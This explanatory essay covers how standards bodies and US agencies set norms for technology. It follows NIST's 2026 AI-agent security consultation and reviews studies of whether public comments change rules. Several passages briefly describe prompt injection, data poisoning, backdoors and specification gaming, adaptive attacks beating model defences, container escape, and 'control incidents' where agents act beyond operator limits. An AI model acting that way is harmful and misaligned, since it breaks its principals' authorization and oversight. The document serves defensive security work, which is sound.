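# How Standards Bodies Gather Evidence and Set Norms for Fast-Moving Technology, and What This Means for AI Agents

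## What do standards bodies do when rules come too slowly?

Standards bodies write shared technical norms, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps by which a web browser and a server set up an encrypted connection. Most of these norms are voluntary at first. Governments write binding rules, but a major US rule usually takes one to four years, and a new technology can change a lot in that time. Companies and governments therefore often turn to standards bodies before any specific law exists. The newest case is the AI agent, an AI system that takes actions in other systems with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts text for a person to use, an agent can send an email or move money itself.

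A *standard* is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, doing or measuring something, usually in enough detail that someone can check whether a product meets it. A *regulation* (Americans also say *rule*) is a requirement that a government agency issues under powers granted by the legislature. It has the force of law, and a company that breaks it can face penalties. A *voluntary framework* is published guidance that nobody is legally required to follow when it comes out, and it tends to be looser than a standard. The best-known one for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same requirement, such as keeping logs for six months, could appear in any of the three, but the consequences for a company that ignored it would differ.

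### Who writes the norms

StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce, founded in 1901 as the national measurement institute. NIST cannot fine a company or order a product off the market, and it has no control over other federal agencies' standards work, though it advises them. Some statutes nevertheless require federal agencies to follow its documents, according to IEEE's *NIST Standards*, while state governments and private firms mostly adopt them by choice because they trust NIST's technical judgment.

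Private non-profit groups write most US standards. NIST cites the National Fire Protection Association and IEEE, the engineers' society, as examples. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also a private non-profit, administers and coordinates this voluntary system. It accredits the groups that write standards but does not write them itself, and it represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

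ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have national standards bodies as members, one for each country, and run a joint committee on information technology that covers AI. Neither can compel anyone to follow its standards. Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC can have legal effect. The European Commission can ask them for a standard, known as a harmonised standard, to support an EU statute. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the statute. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that the internet runs on. People take part as individuals, not as representatives of countries or companies, and the IETF's only real power comes from software makers choosing to build what it publishes.

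### How a US agency makes a binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the working steps in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and the legal requirements in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The agency decides to act, because a statute orders it to, because someone petitions it, or because its own staff see a problem. Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and can be a major part of the whole.
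2. Lawyers, economists and subject experts draft the rule and a preamble giving the reasons for it. If the rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, they also analyse its costs and benefits.
3. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews significant drafts, generally within 90 days. This is more than a formality. Of the 12 rules in GAO's 2009 sample that went through the review, 10 came out changed, and in five of those the regulatory text itself changed.
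4. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must name the legal authority for the rule and give its terms or describe the issues.
5. Anyone may send comments, commonly for 60 days, and the agency puts them in a public file, the docket.
6. The agency revises the rule, answers the significant comments (a duty that GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) also records), sends a significant rule back to OIRA and publishes the final text. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule, which gives Congress time to reject it.

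After that, people affected by the rule can sue. A court may throw the rule out if the agency failed to address a serious objection or if the final text differs too much from the proposal. This risk limits how much the agency can change later, so it has to do much of the work early to get the draft nearly right before the public sees it.

An agency can issue a rule without first proposing it when it finds "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 as interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal, many of them during the pandemic. The Act also exempts general statements of policy and rules that only interpret existing law. A voluntary framework falls outside the procedure because it isn't binding.

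Estimates of how long the full procedure takes depend a good deal on how it is measured. The 16 rules in GAO's 2009 case studies took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, but GAO warned that its sample was not representative. *What Regulatory Ossification?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would like rulemaking to be harder, found a median of 401 days across 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cato counted from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda, while GAO counted from the agency's own first milestone. Cato's median also obscures the slow cases, including 40 rules that took more than five years. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, finished only four rules in the ten years Cato covered, at an average of about a decade each.

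Scholars have argued for decades over whether procedure has "ossified" rulemaking. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and judged the evidence of a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best". The law professor Richard Pierce replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that many people with direct knowledge of particular agencies had seen the damage. The Interior Department before 1990 is also a rather distant sample for technology policy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives a more recent case, in which an agency took three years to change one number, the air-quality limit for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 comments. But Cato points out that the Obama administration issued 61 major rules in little more than two years under two big new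 statutes, on banking and health insurance. So some of the delay depends on how much a government wants the rules.

A request for information (RFI) is a much lighter process. An agency publishes questions before it has proposed anything, and anyone may answer. The agency has no duty to reply or to act afterwards, so it can move in weeks. NIST put out an RFI on the security of AI agents in early 2026. An *advance notice of proposed rulemaking* is similar, but agencies use it when they already have a rule in mind. The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention this step, according to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*, and the agency must still publish a full proposal later. The step may slow rulemaking. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice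 as long as those without. Agencies probably use advance notices for harder subjects, though, so the notices themselves may explain only part of the gap.

### Why the rules lag

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the problem in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control is harder by then largely because people have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. By the time scientists understood smog from cars, for example, whole suburbs depended on driving.

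Collingridge proposed practical ways to loosen his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the rest of his work. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. Voluntary standards fit some of this advice, because a committee can revise its document without waiting for a legislature. They can also conflict with it, because a protocol becomes expensive to change once every manufacturer has built to it.

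The law professor Gary Marchant has done much to develop the related idea of the *pacing problem*. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he described it as the point "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". If agencies could write a good rule in a week, the pacing problem would mostly disappear, but Collingridge's problem would remain because they would still not know which harms to write about.

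Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also sees gaps in what regulators cover. They have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, but no existing agency was responsible for some of the AI risks he lists, including biased algorithms and technological unemployment. Laws written to cover future technology can also fall short. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how Congress tried to make the 1976 Copyright Act technology-neutral, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes that nobody had foreseen. Lawmakers in this position either regulate without the facts or do nothing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had widely deployed their systems.

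### Why US agencies use private standards

US agencies relied on private standards long before AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the policy in Circular A-119 in the 1980s. Congress put it into statute with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996. In the 1998 version of the Circular, OMB states that section 12(d) of the Act was meant to do this.

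The Act requires agencies to use technical standards from *voluntary consensus standards bodies*, which are committees that work by agreement among interested parties under rules on openness, balance and objections. Agencies are exempt when such a standard would conflict with other law or be impractical, according to EPA's *Summary of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*, but an agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why. The Act also directs agencies to send staff to these committees when this serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget, according to the statute's text in govinfo's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* (2014). DOE's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* describes the change as the executive branch moving from developing its own standards to being a customer for other people's.

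These requirements still apply. OMB last revised the Circular in January 2016, and in October 2025 NIST published the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025), which tracks the cases where agencies used their own standards instead. In practice, an agency writing a technical rule must first look at what private committees have already produced. People who sit on a committee for AI agents today may therefore be drafting part of a later regulation.

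### The case against relying on soft law

Marchant uses the term *soft law* for instruments that set expectations government cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, codes of conduct and voluntary programmes. He favours them for AI, but only as a second-best option. Organisations can adopt and revise them quickly, try several at once, and apply them across borders and agency mandates. He also acknowledges that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" don't, that the wording is often too vague to measure compliance, and that a company can use a code to appear to act while changing nothing.

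Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised, according to Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

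These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that says little about it would score badly. Some signatories also barely develop models, so a promise about model weights makes little sense for them. The 17% score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the weights are guarded. But it does mean that the public could not tell, and nobody had set up a way to find out. The commitments were vaguer than a proper technical standard, so the study is stronger evidence against loose promises than against standards with tests attached.

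Marchant argues that organizations outside government can often enforce standards. Leading journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who ignore the field's agreed standards, and insurers can require firms to follow a code as a condition of cover. This works where the enforcer controls something the researcher or firm needs. Marchant admits that enforcement is harder for AI where following a guideline would reduce companies' profits.

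Soft law may not be quick either. *Position* (2026), which favours ISO-like protocols for AI, addresses the objection that standards will also lag behind innovation. Marchant's own example gives that objection some support. IEEE launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and planned to finish its fourteen standards by the end of 2021, which is no faster than the average rulemaking time GAO reported.

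### Agents, authorization and audit trails

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her a train to Boston for under $100, and gives it access to her calendar, her email and a payment card. The railway's website first has to establish whose agent this is, which is called *authentication*. Once the site and the bank know that, *authorization* determines what the agent may do. It may read the calendar and buy one ticket within the limit. It may not book a hotel or delete her email, even though the access she gave it might technically let it do both. If the agent hands the payment to another agent, it passes on part of its authority, which is called *delegation*. The $100 limit should also apply to the second agent.

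Suppose a $400 first-class fare turns up on her statement. An *audit trail* is a record of who did what, and on whose authority, that someone can check afterwards. A good one would show whether she raised the limit herself, the agent ignored it, or text on a web page tricked the agent into spending more. Without one, she and the railway would have little evidence except the agent's own account of what happened.

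Ordinary software raises these questions too, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it is hard to grant it enough authority for the task and no more. By 2019 IEEE was already working on a standard for personal AI agents that covered, among other things, how people grant access and permission to their data. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines to feed into industry-led standards, along with research on how to authenticate agents. NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization and took comments on it until 2 April 2026.

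## What does a request for information produce?

NIST's January 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents is a good example to follow from start to finish because most of the process was public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for weaknesses and works with companies on voluntary security standards, published the request on 8 January under docket number NIST-2025-0035. Anyone could comment during the 60 days to 9 March. NIST accepted comments only through regulations.gov, where it promised to post all relevant ones without changes or redactions.

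### What NIST asked

In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI's staff defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools to act with. They asked for evidence only about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excluded ordinary chatbots. They also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

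Agents share many flaws with ordinary software, but CAISI was interested in the risks that come from the model inside them. An attacker can corrupt the data the model trains on (data poisoning) or hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent later reads (indirect prompt injection). Someone may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. A model can do damage even if nobody has tampered with it, for instance by meeting the letter of its task in a way its designers never wanted (specification gaming).

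The notice contains 24 lettered questions under five topics:

1. **Threats.** Which security risks are particular to agents, how do they change over time, and do they put people off using agents?
2. **Practices.** Which controls work, how mature are they, and which existing guidelines do companies already follow?
3. **Assessment.** How can a developer find weaknesses before release and detect incidents afterwards? What should the maker of a model tell the firms that build on it?
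4. **Deployment environments.** How can an operator limit what an agent reaches, monitor it and undo what it has done?
5. **Everything else.** Where should government help, what needs research, and what can other countries or other fields teach?

NIST marked nine of the 24 questions as priorities for respondents with little time. These nine cover threats and how they evolve, controls and existing guidelines, assessment methods, and ways to constrain, reverse and monitor what agents do. A respondent who answered only those would have skipped the questions about multi-agent systems and about how agents interact with other parties' systems, where most delegation problems arise. None of the 24 mentions agent identity or audit trails by name, although the question on monitoring comes close to covering audit trails.

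NIST encouraged respondents to send concrete examples, case studies and recommendations from their own experience. It set hardly any rules for evidence, beyond asking respondents to attach copies of any studies they relied on that were not widely available. NIST said in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that it would use the answers for voluntary guidelines and for CAISI's own research and tests. It addressed the request mainly to people who build or deploy agents and to computer security researchers. Members of the public could also reply, but few of the questions would have made sense to someone whose only experience with an agent was having it delete their emails.

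### Who answered

More than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the deadline, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, which took the number from the docket. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and counted "over 80" substantive comments, or roughly one in eleven.

They do not define "substantive" where they give the count, and a reader with a different threshold might have counted 50 or 200. The two numbers also don't show what the other 850 or so comments contained, and some may be short notes from individuals who make a good point. Still, citing 930 comments as a measure of how much evidence NIST collected probably overstates it several times over.

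Wallsten and Oh Lam link to about 70 filings, most of them from companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Lockheed Martin. About a dozen come from trade associations and a handful from university groups. The list also includes one state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and a Japanese committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. The filings are a reasonable cross-section of the people who make and sell agents and agent security, but far fewer come from people affected by what the agents do.

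The filers also chose which questions to answer. OpenAI addressed all nine priority questions and three more, Google concentrated on the first two topics, and Intel addressed only the fifth. Each question drew a different group of respondents, so the docket cannot be read as a survey. A company that said nothing about how to undo an agent's actions may have had no view, no time, or no wish to discuss it in public.

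### The official summary

NIST published a summary in May as report AI 800-5, ten weeks after comments closed and 130 days after the notice. That is about a third of the median time the Cato Institute found for a major rule. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters "widely agreed" that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards.

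The abstract gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether "widely" means most of the 930 comments or most of the 80 long ones. It also leaves out who disagreed. This may be good enough for an agency that wants a general sense of the field, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether small developers and large cloud companies wanted the same things.

A second reason to be careful with the agreement on novel threats is that NIST's question presupposed them. NIST asked respondents to describe the "unique" threats to agents, "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", so anyone who thought agents were ordinary software with ordinary security problems would have had to dispute the question first. NIST had also written in the background to the notice that security problems could hold back adoption. Many of the filers sell products that protect agents, which gave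 them a commercial reason to say the threats were new. The summary is therefore good evidence that the industry accepts NIST's framing, but weaker evidence that the framing is right. The finding about existing practices is a bit stronger, because NIST asked openly which guidelines were relevant and where they might not be appropriate.

### What the filers wanted

Of the ten themes Wallsten and Oh Lam list, the most common was a request that NIST extend its existing documents instead of building a new framework. Amazon, Microsoft, the telecoms association USTelecom and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all asked for this. They wanted *profiles* or *overlays*, which are supplements that adapt a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. A company that already follows the NIST catalogue would then only have to learn what was different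 about agents.

That preference is sensible, but it was also easy to express, because NIST had named its own documents in the notice and large companies have already paid to comply with them. CSET has no compliance department to protect, so its agreement is somewhat stronger evidence.

Another theme was that developers should not rely on the model to refuse a bad instruction. Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike were among those who wanted at least one *deterministic* layer outside the model, meaning a control that applies a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. In the train example, the bank's payment system would reject any charge above $100, whatever the agent decided. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported this with research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. This theme has the strongest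 evidence of all, because other researchers can repeat the attacks.

A large group, including Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson, wanted NIST to treat each agent as a separate identity, with its own credentials, limited permissions and a way to revoke them very quickly. They agreed on the principle more than on the design. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed using them as the basis for naming agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever architecture NIST picks will become the default that everyone else has to build to, which would give its designer a lasting advantage.

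In response to NIST's request for information, only ACT, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the risk that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. NIST hadn't asked about competition, and the firms most likely to benefit had little reason to bring it up.

Filers raised points about logging that NIST had not asked about. Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET said that standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped. BSA, a software trade group, encouraged NIST to study "cryptographic chains of custody", which would record what an agent is authorized to do in a form that is hard to alter later. Both points bear directly on audit trails, and a tick-box questionnaire would probably have missed them.

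### Data and opinion

The filings differ in the kind of evidence they offer. Trade associations mostly argued from principle. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned against overly prescriptive rules. TechNet, another technology lobby, made the same case by analogy with aviation, where it said regulators had set outcomes according to risk and let manufacturers choose their designs. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before its planes carry passengers, whereas TechNet and the other associations were asking for voluntary guidance. The Consumer Technology Association offered a forecast of $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030, but this is not evidence of how to secure an agent.

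The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI laboratories, could draw on knowledge that few outsiders have. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), it argued that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but that the model and the software around it carry risks that older methods were not designed for. It identified gaps in guidance on granting agents access to tools and on how several agents should work together. It also said that many laboratories were already developing new defences against prompt injection, but gave no success rates, so NIST would have to trust the claim or test the defences itself.

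Academics offered more evidence. In its filing, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking. The researchers had measured agents' reliability, and they pointed NIST to a preprint and a public interactive dashboard. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, they argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% (one failure in 1,000 to one in 100,000 attempts), well above what agents achieve today. The data are the researchers' own, so they are not independent support for the argument, but sceptics can at least check them.

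*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) is a filing by the threat-modelling subgroup of the OpenID Foundation, whose standards are widely used for authentication and authorization on the internet. Threat modelling means working through a system on paper to find who might attack it, where and how. Other engineers can check the reasoning for mistakes, which makes it stronger evidence than opinion, but it does not measure how often attacks happen. The foundation maintains some of the standards NIST might choose, so it has both expertise and a stake in the result.

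Because NIST would post comments unredacted, it told people not to include confidential business information, which made hard data scarcer. The most useful evidence from a company that runs agents would be its records of what went wrong, how often attackers targeted the agents and how often they succeeded, and few companies publish these. Companies could submit their conclusions, but hardly the records others would need to test them.

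### What NIST could take from the docket

An RFI is a good way to survey a field. In two months NIST learned which problems people kept raising, which of its documents they already used, and which ones they thought didn't fit. It also found people to talk to. Filers that describe a specific technical choice are easy to follow up with. Cognition AI, for example, argued for running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so an agent that breaks out of one may reach everything else on the machine. CAISI's engineers can check that claim regardless of who made it.

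The request for information also gave 930 commenters the chance to object to NIST's definition of an agent system, which has barely changed since. By October 2026 NIST had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was writing "SI agents" where the notice had "AI agents". But *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as a model and its scaffolding software in almost the same sentence as the notice. The main difference is that agent systems now "typically" consist of these parts.

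The same document introduces a new term, "SI control incident", for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks limits its operator had set. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST in March that the existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while authorized to be in the system. The new definition partly fills that gap. The filings may have prompted it, but the agencies could easily have seen the need themselves.

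Other people can use the docket as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the OpenAI and Perplexity filings alongside research papers and technical standards. Citing filings is useful because companies often include information in them that they have not published elsewhere. But readers may mistake a company's claim for a finding when they see it in a reference list, even though nobody at NIST or elsewhere has reviewed it.

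An RFI doesn't determine how much weight each comment should get. One trade association may speak for hundreds of firms, and some of those firms also file on their own behalf, so NIST can receive the same view several times. A count of filings for and against a proposal would describe only the people who chose to write in, who are not a representative sample. NIST staff have to judge the arguments on their merits, and the procedure doesn't require them to explain how.

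### The second route: a paper on agent identity

While the RFI was still open, another part of NIST asked much narrower questions about agents than CAISI had. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs projects that demonstrate how to put security standards into practice. On 5 February it published a concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which describes a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST wanted to know whether the project was worth doing, what it should include and whether a demonstration was the right format.

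People emailed their comments until 2 April, and there was no public docket. NIST warned that it might have to release the comments under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, but that is very different from posting them all online. The two comment periods overlapped by about a month, so a company that sold identity software had two NIST consultations to answer at once.

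The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the NIST staff behind the paper. That is a lot for a short paper about a possible demonstration project. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted the substantive responses to the RFI, but nobody has published a similar count for this paper, and an outsider would find it hard to make one because there is no docket.

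Some respondents put their letters online themselves, and two of these show that the subject attracts people with something to sell. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID introduces itself as a builder of digital identity infrastructure and argues from its experience with credentials and identity wallets. That experience is relevant, but the company also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, GrokingClaw Labs says it ran into every gap the concept paper describes and then built a tool to close them, with 8,600 lines of code and 67 passing tests.

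GrokingClaw also reports that its agents solved 75.4% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That is 353 successes in 468 attempts, but the full test has 500 problems. If the other 32 count as failures, the rate is about 71%. Either way, an agent's skill at fixing bugs doesn't affect whether a website can tell whose agent it is. A reviewer could work this out in a few minutes, but doing the same for 600 letters would take many hours, and most claims about private products are harder to check.

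The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it has also dropped the fixed comment period and will now release material piece by piece and review feedback as it comes in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the first post in a blog series, came out in August and covered familiar security failings such as people sharing their passwords with agents. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and Galluzzo's talk in November was to explain how the feedback had shaped the planned project.

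NIST's August post shows how rolling review can make it harder to trace a topic to its source. NIST says the topics come from the public comments and from its wider conversations with people in the field, but it does not separate the two. A reader cannot tell whether 400 commenters complained about shared passwords or a few experts mentioned them in a meeting.

Readers replied directly beneath NIST's post, and some disagreed with its main argument that today's identity standards are the foundation for future ones. One replied that permissions control what an agent can reach, not what it does there. Another pointed out that an agent may have valid authorization at every step and still drift away from what its user intended. These are serious objections, and NIST received them before it had written any guidance. Several other replies advertised the writer's own product, which the page's rules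 forbid.

Rolling review suits a technology that changes every few months because NIST can publish a small piece, see what people object to and correct the next one. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. But a deadline produces a fixed set of documents that outsiders can examine. Anyone who doubts NIST's summary of the RFI can open the docket and read the comments, as Wallsten and Oh Lam did. To check the NCCoE's summary, they have to file a records request or hope that enough commenters have published their own letters. NIST could remove most of this difference by posting the emails as they arrive.

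## Whose comments change the outcome?

NIST's docket on agent security shows who commented and what they wanted, but not which comments changed anyone's mind. Researchers have mostly looked for such influence in binding rules, where anyone can compare the proposal with the final text. After nearly thirty years they still disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### Does the final rule move towards business?

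*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two early studies, one from 1998 and one from 2002 on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Neither found much evidence that taking part gave business disproportionate influence.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared what commenters asked for with the final rules, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

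This design takes the direction of change into account, so if industry asks for a weaker rule and gets a stricter one, that counts as a loss. But thirty-odd rules is a small sample, because each rule has only one outcome no matter how many comments it attracted.

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments, and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. If that holds more widely, lobbyists should have the most influence on technical rules that politicians ignore. Agencies also respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to work by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar that the Niskanen Center discusses in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*.

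Counting changes alone would overstate commenters' influence, because an agency concedes little when it only clarifies a rule's wording. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made a change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

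### Getting cited and getting your way

A simpler measure is whether the agency mentions a comment when it explains the final rule. But agencies have a legal reason to mention even comments that didn't change the rule. Courts long treated a failure to answer comments as one sign that a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described answering them as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act (Levin 2025, *Yale Law Journal Forum*).

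Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Tran and colleagues also found that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will survive in court, while keeping the policy decision for themselves. The Mercatus study similarly found that agencies answered comments on a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed the policy because of them.

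The remaining third is best read as an upper limit on how often cited comments worked, because the agency may have made some of those changes for other reasons.

Love's result also affects how to read studies that treat citation as success. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examines comments from members of Congress on rules the SEC proposed between 2010 and 2022. It finds that the SEC cited higher-quality comments more, and did not favour committee chairs or members of the majority party. The citations are good evidence of which letters SEC staff thought worth answering, but weaker evidence of which letters changed the rule.

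### Provision by provision

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate requirements, and most commenters care about only a few of them. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) therefore studies individual provisions, using 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. A language model extracted each obligation, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and identified which comments addressed it. A separate program then compared the proposed and final wording to determine whether EPA had kept, edited, rewritten or dropped the obligation. Fan and Yao checked samples by hand without seeing the software's answers and mostly agreed with the language model.

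EPA revised 69.0% of the provisions that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the others. This gap combines differences between rules with differences within them, so it doesn't by itself show that EPA was responding to comments. Suppose EPA changes 70% of the provisions in a controversial rule and 40% in a less controversial one. If most comments go to the controversial rule, provisions with many comments will have a higher revision rate overall, even if the comments made no difference within either rule.

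When Fan and Yao compared provisions only with others in the same rule, heavily discussed provisions had 1.54 times the odds of being revised. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are consistent with a slight negative effect, no effect, or nearly triple the odds. Comments may well matter within a rule, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether they do.

The direction of the comments made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62.3% of the provisions that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. If comments worked like votes, opposition should have produced more change. However, some provisions were in both groups, and the figures count any revision, so a company that asked EPA to loosen a limit and saw it tightened counts the same as one that got what it wanted. Yackee and Yackee's older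 and much smaller study has a better measure of whether agencies moved the way commenters wanted.

Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed provisions. Even if EPA had revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to provisions that nobody mentioned. The true share is probably lower, because Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments in these dockets. This is partly because many organisations send their arguments as attachments, and Fan and Yao recovered text from just 1,634 of these. So the study is most likely to have missed the long filings in which company lawyers go through a rule clause by clause.

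The rates also depend on how the software identifies two passages as the same provision. Andrew Leahey, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation in 2026, reported that only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. Fan and Yao, who built on his method, found that EPA left 46.4% unchanged and lightly edited another 20.7%. When they required a match to be in the same numbered section, the share they classed as substantively modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because EPA often renumbers sections without changing what they require. The differences between groups of provisions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

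Fan and Yao also tried to separate organisations from individuals. Among 115 heavily discussed provisions that EPA changed, organisations dominated the comments on 87% of those with only editorial changes and 57% of those with substantive changes. They conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because groups differ in their ability to identify the provisions that matter to them and argue about them. That is plausible, but only 15 of the 115 provisions had purely editorial changes, and the researchers had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations. Under a stricter classification, organisations dominated just 4 of 111 provisions, too few to compare.

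### Why a match does not prove influence

Suppose an industry group asks for a later deadline and the final rule contains one. The comment may have persuaded the agency, but a court ruling, the agency's own engineers or the White House might have done so instead. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through White House review and found that rules were more likely to change during that review when groups lobbied. The pattern held when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A researcher who looked only at the docket could credit the comments with changes that came from this lobbying.

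An agency that expects industry to demand a weaker rule can propose a stricter rule than it wants and then soften it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters 2011) considers this possibility in its study of EPA's rules on toxic air emissions. The comments would then appear to have changed the outcome, although the agency got roughly the rule it had wanted from the start.

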